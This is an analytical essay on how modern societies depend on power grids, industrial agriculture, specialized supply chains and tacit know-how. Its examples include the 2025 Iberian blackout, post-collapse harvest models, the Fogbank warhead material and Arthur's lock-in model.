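In the half hour before the blackout, power on the Iberian grid twice began to oscillate. Investigators traced the first episode to the control electronics of a renewable plant. The second was a known pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe, like weights joined by springs. Operators stopped both with standard remedies. They reconnected about ten transmission lines, cut exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. All three steps raised the voltage, the first two because they left less current on each line.

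By 12:32 the oscillations had gone and the voltage was within its limits. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's 472-page report, gives the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 onwards | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and small ones lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
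| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid is dead |

Each plant had been absorbing some reactive power and putting some current on the lines, so when it disconnected, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect themselves. EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a briefing by an American research institute, notes that operators held reserves for the sudden loss of 2,000 MW, and that a little over 2,500 MW of generation had been lost by the time the cascade ran out of control.

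The automatic defences worked as designed but didn't help. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and automatic equipment cuts off customers to restore the balance. In Spain this begins at 49 hertz, just below the normal 50. But customers' motors absorb reactive power, and their demand keeps current on the lines, so cutting them off raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that, according to the investigation, neither blocking the cuts nor having more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would have saved the grid. Many commentators had blamed Spain for lacking inertia.

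### What the investigators found

The panel found several causes. Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Several conventional stations that operators relied on to control voltage gave the required response less than 75% of the time, and Spanish rules set no penalty for this. Operators had to switch reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Spain also let the voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts, the level at which some plants were entitled to disconnect. Others disconnected at lower voltages because their protection settings were wrong.

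Portugal had tighter voltage limits than Spain and used its renewable plants to help control voltage. It lost no generation until 12:33:18, and then the failure of Spain's grid caused Portugal's to fail too.

These are mostly ordinary faults with known remedies. Spain began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, and in April 2026 its competition regulator opened investigations into the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the large power companies. Bialek reported in August that the investigations had not yet produced results. A month after the blackout, Red Eléctrica had said that its operators followed the established procedures. That may well be true, but the procedures were part of the problem. Still, a grid does fairly well on the fifth question this report asks about every system, who steers it, because people can name its owners and regulators, and the government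 can change the rules they work under.

It does less well on predictability. The investigators never established why most of the plants in the third group disconnected. They also had little information on rooftop solar panels, many of which switched off automatically as the voltage rose. Bialek worries more broadly that software now controls much of what physics used to determine, and that engineers understand a single inverter (the device that connects a solar or wind plant to the grid) far better than thousands operating together.

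### Why it took hours and not weeks

Recovery began within minutes. The times below come from ENTSO-E (2025), the engineering magazine PAC World, Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) and Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:43–12:44 | A line from France energizes the first Spanish substation |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco is live |
| 15:30 | Eight self-started islands are running in Spain |
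| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black start stations succeed after earlier failures |
| 18:36 | The first line between Spain and Portugal is live |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| about 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | Red Eléctrica is meeting 99.95% of Spanish demand |

So the main grids took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, though some customers waited longer.

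Attempts to restart the grid from nothing failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to energize those areas from neighbouring ones. Some generating units designed to start without outside power failed to do so. Solar plants that nobody could control made the newly restarted, isolated sections of the grid unstable, and voice links to some power stations and local network companies failed. The panel wants realistic black start tests every three years, and at least 24 hours of communications that don't rely on public telephone networks.

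The most important advantage was probably that almost nothing had broken, because plants and lines had disconnected before the high voltage could damage them. Spain also had 17,000 MW of hydroelectric capacity, and the weather was mild enough that few people needed heating or cooling to stay safe.

Spain's other great advantage was its connection to neighbouring grids that still had power. The links to France had disconnected automatically in time to protect the rest of Europe, and ten minutes later France was sending power to Spain again. EPRI's data show that France supplied at most about 1,500 MW, some 6% of the 25,600 MW of demand that Spain had lost, but this supply was valuable because it was steady. A Spanish power station connected to the French grid could draw starting power from it and match its frequency, while a station in a small electrical island had to help keep the frequency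 stable itself.

Spain and Portugal would very likely have recovered without outside help, since eight islands were running within three hours and both Portuguese stations eventually started on their own. It is hard to say how long Spain would have taken, but areas where the restart failed would have had to wait for a successful island to grow and reach them. ERCOT's range of days to weeks seems a reasonable guide for a large grid with intact equipment and no help. In an outage that long, other stocks begin to matter, such as the batteries in telephone masts and the diesel at hospitals and waterworks.

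### If the transformers are gone

If a blackout's cause also destroys equipment, the grid may need replacement parts as well as power to restart. People worry most about large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, cite a production time of 12–24 months. That figure comes from an older source, and demand has since exceeded what factories can produce. By 2025, buyers commonly waited two to four years.

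Those waits are a poor guide to how long replacement would take in an emergency. Much of the time is spent queueing behind other customers, and governments could reorder the queue, move spares around and accept cruder designs. But these are also the waits when all the factories have power, steel and copper. A grid can be restarted with power from one dam, but replacing transformers takes working factories, and if hundreds of transformers failed across several continents, those factories might be in the blacked-out area.

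Few events could bring down many grids. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics across a continent. An extreme solar storm can drive currents through long power lines and overheat transformers. Cyberattacks, or a pandemic deadly enough to keep staff at home, could also bring down many grids but would leave more of the equipment intact. The best-known solar-storm blackout, in Quebec in March 1989, lasted about nine hours for most customers, because the grid shut down before the storm could ruin much of it. A stronger storm might do more harm, but a quick collapse may protect a grid's transformers.

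### Harvests without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues take a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure as given and ask what would happen to harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across. For each crop, they then fitted a regression of the form

$$\ln \mu = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

where $\mu$ is the expected yield and the $x$ terms describe the cell. Four of them are things that industry affects: nitrogen from fertilizer and manure, pesticides, the share of land under irrigation, and whether farmers use machines. The rest describe temperature, moisture and soil. They fitted the model on 80% of the cells and checked it on the remaining 20%, with a reasonable fit.

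Because the equation gives the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. For wheat, cutting nitrogen use from the highest level in the data to the lowest reduces the yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides reduces it by 39%. A field with both cuts would keep $0.55 \times 0.61$, or about a third, of its yield. This is why the worst local losses are so much larger than the averages.

In the model's first year, farmers have no electric irrigation and only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticide, from leftover stocks, but their tractors still run. From the second year, the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides are all gone. People have eaten most of the livestock and kept one ox or cow for every five hectares to pull ploughs. That animal's manure supplies about 8 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while an intensively farmed wheat field today gets well over 100 kg.

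| Crop | Yield loss, first year | Yield loss, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

North America and Oceania lose the most, about 30% in the first phase and 48% in the second. Europe and South America lose about 25% and then 44%, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses only about 26% on average over the two phases, since many of its farmers use few industrial inputs. But African yields are already low, and the model tends to overestimate low yields, so it probably understates the losses there.

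A regression like this compares different places, and places that use little fertilizer today also differ in other ways. One symptom is that the model predicts higher rice yields without pesticides, which the researchers find surprising and suspect may come from poor data. The model also leaves out seed supply, crop varieties and farmers' skills. Most maize farmers, for example, buy new hybrid seed every year and could not replace it with good seed of their own. Many farmers have never worked with animals, and most modern cattle have never pulled a plough. Including these factors would mostly increase the predicted losses, and an earlier estimate put the drop at 60%.

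The fuel assumption looks generous as well. World stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of diesel, measured as oil equivalent, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Keeping tractors running for a year would therefore take three-quarters of all the diesel, which lorries, freight trains and hospital generators also need.

Still, the results allow a rough estimate of the food supply. If other cereals did as badly as these, a harvest of 3,000 million tonnes would fall to about 2,000 million in the first year and 1,650 million after that. Shared equally, with none fed to animals, that would provide roughly 2,200 and then 1,800 kilocalories per person per day, before subtracting losses and grain kept for seed. The second figure is below what most adults need, though other crops would add something. The study estimates that stored food would last four to seven months,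 which would help during the first year. Much therefore depends on whether engineers can restore some electricity before the stocks run out, and a new transformer usually takes more than a year to arrive.

### Moving the food

Equal sharing is the weakest assumption in that calculation. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the yields from the later phase to a network model of trade in the same four crops. In the model, each country's exports shrink by the same percentage as its harvest, and no country finds new trading partners. Most countries lose 25–50% of their food imports. The pattern of who trades with whom changes little, except for a few countries such as the United Kingdom, Ireland and Iran.

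That rule is simple and probably understates importers' losses. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, of which its people eat 70 and it exports 30, and then it loses 45% of its harvest. Under the model's rule, it would still export 16.5 tonnes. But it has only 55 tonnes left, less than its people used to eat, and a government with hungry voters would be likely to export nothing. Fertilizer exporters did much the same in 2026 over a far smaller shortage. The model also assumes that ships have enough fuel and ports keep working. Importers could easily lose most of their supply, and 25–50% is better read as the loss if every exporter shared the shortage fairly.

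### How many people would die

The best-known answer is that nine in ten Americans would die within a year. The number comes from William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, though people often attribute it to the US government's commission on electromagnetic pulse attack. At a congressional hearing in July 2008, Roscoe Bartlett, a congressman who had read the book before publication, described its death toll and asked whether it was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, replied that it was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country might support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a basically rural economy.

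This estimate is very weak. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, but it was still clearing new farmland, so 31 million was not the most it could feed. By 1900 it had 76 million people and still farmed with horses and almost no synthetic nitrogen. The yield model is also evidence against the estimate. American farmers harvest well over 400 million tonnes of grain a year. Even if they lost 48% of it, about 600 kg would remain for each of 340 million people, or more than 5,000 kilocalories a day.

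None of this shows that most Americans would survive. The grain is in the Midwest, while many people live in coastal cities that would run out of clean water within days. Without fuel, the railways could not carry the grain to those cities. People who need insulin or dialysis would die early in the outage, and disease and violence could kill many more. A death toll in the tens of millions seems quite possible if the whole country lost power for a year, but nobody has a sound basis for a precise figure. The toll would depend mainly on how fast people restored water and transport, which need only a small part of the grid's normal output.

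### Leaving the grid on purpose

A city depends heavily on the grid and could not give it up within a few months. Diesel generators need fuel deliveries, and most rooftop solar systems shut down when the grid does unless they have batteries and the right inverter.

Within a generation, towns could build local grids that have their own solar panels, batteries and backup generators and can run alone when necessary. Most would have good reasons to stay connected, because sharing power over a wide area is cheaper and usually more reliable. But a town that can disconnect and keep its water running depends much less on the national grid, even if it uses the grid every day. It would still depend on electricity and on the factories that make its panels, batteries and transformers.

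## Supply chains and know-how that no one person holds

A town with its own grid still has to buy transformers. The transformer factory buys steel, copper wire, insulating paper and oil from other factories, which have suppliers of their own. Nobody along the chain could make a transformer alone. This does no harm while everyone keeps working, since each person needs to know only one part of the job. If some of them stop, others have to take over using whatever they left behind. Who could rebuild an industrial system depends largely on how well this works, and some of the best evidence comes from a secret material in American nuclear warheads.

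### From a pencil to a chip

In 1776, Adam Smith gave the classic account of the division of labour. He wrote that ten men who split pin-making into separate operations could produce 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained man working alone would certainly not make twenty. The gain comes from practice and from tools designed for a single step. When the work is divided this way, no worker has to know how to make a whole pin.

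Leonard Read, an American campaigner for free markets, extended the point to the whole economy in his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*. The narrator is a pencil, which claims that no single person knows how to make one. The cedar comes from the west coast of the United States, where loggers need saws, trucks and rope. The graphite comes from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), and the eraser contains rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies and pumice from Italy. Read counts millions of contributors, including the people who supply the loggers' coffee. They respond to prices and orders without anyone directing them, and Read concluded that governments should leave them alone.

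The claim that no one person knows how to make a pencil is true of the pencils sold in shops, but much less true of simpler writing tools. In the sixteenth century, people wrote with sticks of graphite wrapped in string. When war cut France off from English graphite in the 1790s, Nicolas-Jacques Conté worked out how to bake powdered graphite with clay, which is still roughly how manufacturers make pencil leads. A country that lost its pencil industry would be inconvenienced for a while, so nobody depends on pencils in the sense used here.

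An advanced computer chip is a harder case, because no cruder version does the same job. Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and for the finest patterns they use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that can do this, according to ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck*. ASML's *Our business strategy* explains that the light comes from a laser that fires 60,000 times a second at tiny droplets of tin, turning them into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors of more than 100 layers, which ASML developed with the German optics firm ZEISS.

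ASML's *2025 Annual Report* puts the company's suppliers at 5,100. The figure is a loose measure of complexity. It probably includes firms that have little to do with the machines, and it leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers. ASML is also only one link in the chain, and several of the others are just as narrow:

| Step or part | Main or only firms |
|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | ZEISS |
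| Software for designing chips | Cadence and Synopsys |
| Making the most advanced chips at scale | TSMC and Samsung, recently joined by Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

Most of these names come from an archived list by MacroPolo, a former research group on China's economy. The list predates Intel's return to the leading chipmakers. Dataquest's *Who really controls chip supply?* carries an analysis by Yole Group, a market research firm, which found that further down the supply chain, vacuum modules, radio-frequency power supplies and other subsystems each come from a small set of suppliers. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* points out that less famous parts of the chain also depend on a few countries, including the equipment for handling wafers and depositing thin layers on them.

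Chains like this look as if they should break all the time. Suppose a machine needs 100 parts, each from a single supplier, and each supplier has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With two suppliers for every part, the chance that both suppliers of some part fail in the same year is only about 1%. ASML sold 535 machines of various kinds in 2025, so its supply chain evidently holds up much better than the first calculation suggests. Companies keep stocks of parts and send engineers to help struggling suppliers, and in 2013 ASML bought the firm that made its light sources. These measures depend on a working economy. The benefit of a second supplier also depends on the two failing independently, and a long blackout that reached both would stop them together, which is called a common-mode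 failure.

If ASML vanished, nobody could replace it within a few months. MacroPolo says a single machine takes 18 months to build, even with the company and all its suppliers in place. But existing machines would run for as long as the spare parts lasted, and most chips don't need EUV at all. Factories began using it for mass production only around 2019, when the world already depended on computers. The chip shortage that stopped car plants in 2021 mostly involved cheap, older designs. Losing EUV would mainly affect phones, data centres and AI, while power grids and fertilizer plants would still have the kind of chips they already use.

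### How many people it takes

Narrow specialities may limit how small an industrial society could be. In a 2010 blog post, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that it would take between 100 million and one billion people to maintain the technology of the time. Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* quotes his reasons. The upper figure is roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. (The first four alone had about 1.1 billion people in 2010, so he was rounding down.) For the lower figure, he started with civil aviation, which might need half a million specialists by itself, then allowed for mining, refining, universities and other fields.

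Stross was criticizing the idea of space colonization. In a longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he writes that the crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it with the tools and skills on board, while an airliner's crew could not do the same for their aircraft. He concludes that a Mars colony could be independent only if it began with about a hundred million people.

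The most useful part of his argument is the example of a niche that needs only 500 experts worldwide but has to train 20 new ones a year. Those numbers imply a 25-year career, because a stable group of 500 would then lose $500/25 = 20$ people a year. If training takes five years and one teacher can handle five trainees, the niche needs 100 trainees and 20 teachers. If one trainee in five drops out at the end, it has to admit 25 people a year, which raises the totals to 125 trainees and 25 teachers. Keeping 500 experts at work therefore takes about 650 people.

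That overhead is modest. What sets a minimum population is that the niche doesn't shrink much when the population does. A world with half as many people needs fewer jet engines, but it still needs people who know how to cast turbine blades. If there are $n$ such niches and a fraction $f$ of the population works in them, the smallest population that can fill them all is

$$P = \frac{650\,n}{f}$$

If one person in ten does this kind of work, Stross's range corresponds to between 15,000 and 150,000 niches, but nobody has counted them. Many niches could probably manage with 50 experts each if people accepted fewer models of each product and slower progress. The range is therefore a guess, although it shows which numbers a better estimate would need.

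The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2025), argues from history in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* that a billion people are enough. In the second half of the twentieth century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy required, apart from some raw materials, and their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980. He also makes a smaller estimate from the United States, where trade is about 20% of output. He starts with an American population of 400 million, then adds 100 million people abroad who produce for Americans and another 100 million who supply those producers, which gives 600 million. The American population is nearer 340 million, so the same method gives about 540 million.

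The two writers hardly disagree. Both base their upper figures on the observation that a bloc of about a billion people made nearly everything for itself, and Quiggin cites Stross's lower figure without disputing it. Working from what a real bloc produced is the sounder method, but the OECD of 1980 is evidence only about the technology of 1980. That is good enough for grids, ammonia plants and antibiotics, but it doesn't show how many people it takes to make an EUV machine. The Soviet Union was mostly self-sufficient in the older technologies with under 300 million people, though it bought many of its ammonia plants from the West.

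The American estimate is weaker because it measures trade by value. The United States spends a tiny share of its output on EUV machines from ASML, but its most advanced chip factories could not have opened without them. Sulfur, too, was hard to replace in 2026 despite being cheap.

Marginal Revolution estimates, casually by its own description, that if the world had only one billion people, mostly from the wealthier countries, they would be about 15% poorer than they are now. With today's proportion of poor people, maintaining living standards would take a much larger population.

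How the world's population falls to a billion also matters. Quiggin describes a decline through falling birth rates, which on the projections he uses would reach that level around 2400, so people would have centuries to decide which specialities to keep. A catastrophe that killed seven people in eight at random would leave about 60 of Stross's 500 experts, enough to rebuild the group. A speciality with ten experts would have a $(7/8)^{10}$ chance of losing them all, or about 26%. Real experts tend to live near their employer, so a disaster in one town could kill most of them.

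### How techniques disappear

Know-how can also disappear without a disaster. If Stross's niche stopped training people, it would still have 300 experts after ten years, and a visitor might notice nothing wrong, but it would have none after 25 years.

Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav (2008), in *Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times*, built an economic model of why people stop passing a technique on. Output in the model is

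$$Z = K^{1-\alpha} \int_0^N x(j)^{\alpha}\, dj$$

where $K$ is land, $N$ is the number of specialized techniques in use, $x(j)$ is how much people make with technique $j$, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, spreading the same work over more techniques produces more, which is the benefit of the division of labour. But each technique also has a fixed cost, so a small population cannot support many of them.

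A simplified version makes this clearer. Suppose each technique takes $\varphi$ workers just to keep it going, and a population of $L$ divides its remaining labour equally. Then

$$Z = (KN)^{1-\alpha}(L - \varphi N)^{\alpha}$$

and output is highest when $N = (1-\alpha)L/\varphi$. The number of techniques worth keeping is proportional to the population. If a plague kills half the people, half the techniques stop paying.

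The crucial assumption is that people teach the next generation only the techniques they use, so the unused half are lost by the time conditions improve. With $\alpha = 1/2$, a population back at its old size would produce about 13% less than before. In a pre-industrial economy, where food limits numbers, the population could not even return to that size until people rediscovered the missing techniques or invented new ones.

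Most of the paper's examples come from western Europe after the fall of Rome. Builders lost the recipe for a cement that hardens under water and, by the paper's account, relearned it only in the early thirteenth century. In 1418 Florence held a competition to design a dome about 143 feet across, although the Pantheon's dome, almost as wide, had stood in Rome for nearly 1,300 years. Filippo Brunelleschi, who built the Florentine dome, studied the Pantheon at length but still had to invent or reinvent his methods, because a finished dome doesn't show how its builders held it up while they worked. Medicine recovered more easily, because scholars in the Islamic world had preserved much of the Greek learning that western Europe lost.

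Population fell in these periods, as the model requires. But the Roman state had also collapsed, and it had been the main customer for aqueducts and giant domes. The examples fit the idea that people forget how to do work that no one pays for anymore, but they are weaker evidence that a smaller population caused the loss.

Tasmania is the most disputed case. The sea cut it off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago, and Aiyar and colleagues, following the writer Jared Diamond, report that its people later lost bone tools, possibly the boomerang, and the ability to catch fish. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a different model, in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original and a few are better, so average skill changes in each generation by

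$$\Delta z = -c + s\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

where $c$ is the typical loss in copying, $s$ is the spread of the results and $N$ is now the number of learners. In a large group someone will probably outdo the teacher. Below a critical size, $e^{c/s - 0.577}$, the losses win.

That critical size is about 4,600 people if $c/s$ is 9 and about 12,400 if it is 10. Nobody can measure the ratio that precisely for crafts that ended thousands of years ago, so the model shows only that such a loss could happen. The political scientist Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, brought the case into the discussion of Stross's question and remarked that it seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence. Other anthropologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and shellfish were better food for the effort, and that their simple tools suited the island. Tasmanians also kept inventing, and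 about 4,000 years ago they began to visit nearby islands, apparently on a new kind of canoe-raft.

Aiyar and colleagues confine their theory to the pre-industrial world because, they say, modern societies store technical knowledge outside people, in books and computers. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that such records are not enough, which implies that an industrial society could lose a technique even with its archives intact. Designers of nuclear weapons rely heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people hold in practice and pass on by working together. If weapons design ceased for a generation, they wrote, restarting it would partly require reinventing it, and in a qualified sense nuclear weapons would have been "uninvented". Within a few years, the US nuclear weapons agency was running something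 close to a test of that idea.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead carried by American and British submarines. Its composition is secret, but outside experts quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* believe that it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, and that it sits between the warhead's two stages. A plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989. The government then dismantled the plant, leaving only a small pilot plant for test batches.

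In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to refurbish the W76, which required new Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditing arm of the US Congress, the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The NNSA recognized this as one of the programme's highest risks and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case everything else failed.

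The agency carried out none of the three properly. In 2003 the pilot plant ran out of money because the agency had moved funds to other weapons. Work resumed in 2004, and staff soon discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. The agency had dropped the substitute almost at once, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had a record in nuclear tests. The United States had stopped such tests in 1992, and computer models were not yet good enough to certify a new material.

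The new plant opened about a year late. Y-12 was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. This was its first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and GAO found that the lack of recent experience made problems more likely. The contractor underestimated how long training staff and calibrating instruments would take, and the two sides disagreed about which safety rules applied.

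| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | The refurbishment programme begins |
| March 2005 | Planned opening of the new plant |
| About March 2006 | Actual opening |
| March 2007 | Final batches turn out to have problems, and the NNSA declares a "Code Blue" |
| September 2007 | The NNSA misses its date for the first refurbished warhead |
| Spring 2008 | The plant makes usable Fogbank |
| September 2008 | Workers complete the first refurbished warhead |

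The batches were too pure. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their modern purification step removed an impurity that the old one had left in, and a later stage of production relied on that impurity. The original makers had never recorded, tested or controlled for this dependence, apparently because they did not know about it. The new team worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and began to measure it.

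This complicates the usual lesson, that the agency lost its tacit knowledge when its experts retired. Experienced workers might have noticed sooner that something was wrong. But they had been repeating a procedure that worked for a reason nobody had found. If none of them knew that the impurity mattered, they would not have mentioned it, and even a perfect archive would not have included it.

In August 2009 the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or the knowledge for making Fogbank. It said that the departure of experienced staff "did complicate the task" and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's answers. The agency has obvious reasons to make reassuring claims about its warheads. But if it did keep the recipe, the case for tacit knowledge is stronger, because it had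 written instructions, money and a new plant and still produced batches it could not use.

The recovery took eight years from the decision to the first good material, but most of that time went on planning, building and waiting. The plant produced usable Fogbank about two years after it opened, which was the time the planners had allowed. GAO noted that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's. An analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's findings as evidence of poor planning and managerial incompetence.

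The cost overrun was $69 million. Fixing Fogbank production cost $22 million, and developing the substitute after all cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept an assembly plant in Texas on standby, with its technicians in practice, while it waited for material. Some popular accounts put the overrun at $92 million because they count the substitute twice. Both figures are small for a programme whose yearly cost estimates ranged from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion, though neither includes the planned cost of the new plant.

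Problems like Fogbank's have also affected the explosives in nuclear weapons. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) examined 11 supply chains for these explosives and found four in which the NNSA needed a new process for some step because it did not understand the old one well. One newly made explosive met its written specification when it left the factory but did not always perform correctly after workers had pressed it into parts. In 2022 the only supplier of another ingredient surprised the NNSA by announcing that it would stop production, though it later agreed to make enough for current needs. Los Alamos now has a research centre dedicated to preserving and teaching weapons knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

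### Rebuilding one thing at a time

The United States recovered the ability to make Fogbank in a few years, for a sum it could easily afford, and came to understand the process better than the original makers had. This is evidence that forgotten industrial knowledge can be recovered. But the country had abandoned the process about ten years earlier and badly wanted it back, and its engineers knew that Fogbank could exist and had old samples to compare with their own.

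They could also rely on the rest of industry. The NNSA credits help from across the nuclear weapons complex and from commercial firms. Its staff could order solvents and instruments, hire university-trained chemists, and run better computer models than they had in 2000. They still had electricity and food while they experimented. When the first batches failed, the Navy replaced ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

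People who had lost many techniques at once would lack much of that help. How quickly they recovered would depend on which techniques relied on others. Ten processes that each took two years to recover could all be back in two years if separate teams worked in parallel. If each process needed the product of the one before, recovering all ten would take twenty years, and any remaining experts would be retiring during that time. Industrial supply chains contain both arrangements, and nobody has mapped them well enough to say which would determine the speed of recovery.

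Survivors rebuilding a grid could also settle for cruder equipment, whereas the NNSA had to reproduce one exact material for a warhead it could not test. A transformer from the 1930s is heavier and wastes more power than a modern one, but it takes fewer specialists and simpler steel to build, so it would probably be the better one to copy.

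## How an optional technology becomes hard to give up

Fertilizer plants and power grids were once optional. A farmer in 1920 could buy synthetic nitrogen or rely on manure, and a waterworks could install electric pumps or keep its steam engines. Both technologies became hard to give up through lock-in, in which using a technology makes it harder to abandon. Four feedbacks drive lock-in: a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, people build other things that depend on it, they scrap the method it replaced, and they lose the skills they no longer use.

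### Returns that grow with adoption

Many technologies improve with use, because users find faults and makers fix them. Others become more valuable as more users adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.

The economist Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how such gains can commit an economy to a technology by accident. The model also appears in an earlier working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever pays better at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B. If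 $n_A$ and $n_B$ people have already chosen each technology, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| Type S | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Type S people abandon their natural preference once A's lead is large enough, that is, when

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

Suppose each person initially values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 7, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.4 to its value. The critical lead is then $3/0.4 = 7.5$, so once A is eight users ahead, everyone who arrives later chooses A. Until one technology is that far ahead, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. On average, it takes $8^2 = 64$ arrivals for one technology to gain an eight-user lead, and each is equally likely to do so.

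The technology that wins can also be the worse one. Suppose now that everyone is alike, and that A is worth $10 + 0.1n$ to its next user and B is worth $7 + 0.3n$, where $n$ is the number of people who have already chosen that technology. The first person chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and everyone after that chooses A too. After 100 people, A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 37 if they had all chosen it. At the start, a government could have got people to choose B by paying the first ten users a total of 16.5. After 100 people have chosen A, it would have to pay the next 44 users a total of about 288.

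Small incentives fail in this situation, but a decision that binds everyone at once can work. One of Arthur's examples is an island whose drivers settle on one side of the road. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on one morning in September 1967, twelve years after about 83% of voters rejected the change.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that supposed lock-in is often just the better product winning. The usual counterexample was the QWERTY keyboard, which was said to have shut out a faster layout designed by August Dvorak. In a 1990 article, they pointed out that the US Navy trial favouring Dvorak's layout was poorly controlled and that Dvorak was probably involved in it. A government trial in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that when a better technology exists, somebody can profit by getting people to switch. In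 the example above, a firm that owned B could spend 16.5 on its first ten users and earn it back later. This can't happen in Arthur's model, where nobody owns or prices either technology.

Recent cases don't clearly support Arthur's argument either. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* cites Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista as markets where an early lead could grow into dominance. But in both, the eventual winner entered later and overtook established rivals.

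The objection is strong if the question is whether markets often pick the worse product. It matters less for dependence, because a product that wins on merit can be just as hard to give up. Synthetic nitrogen beat the alternatives because it worked better, and billions of people now eat food grown with it. In Arthur's model, people need a working machine from the start, so they must choose A or B. The model can explain why switching from A to B gets harder, but not how people came to need one of them.

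### Equipment built around it

People tend to keep using a technology they have already paid for, even when a new one would cost less overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ammonia plant costs $300 a tonne to run and that building it cost another $150 for each tonne it will ever make. A new process costs $400 a tonne, including construction. Anyone starting from nothing would choose the new process, since the old one costs $450 in total. But the owner of the existing plant can't recover the $150, so they compare $300 with $400 and keep the old plant running.

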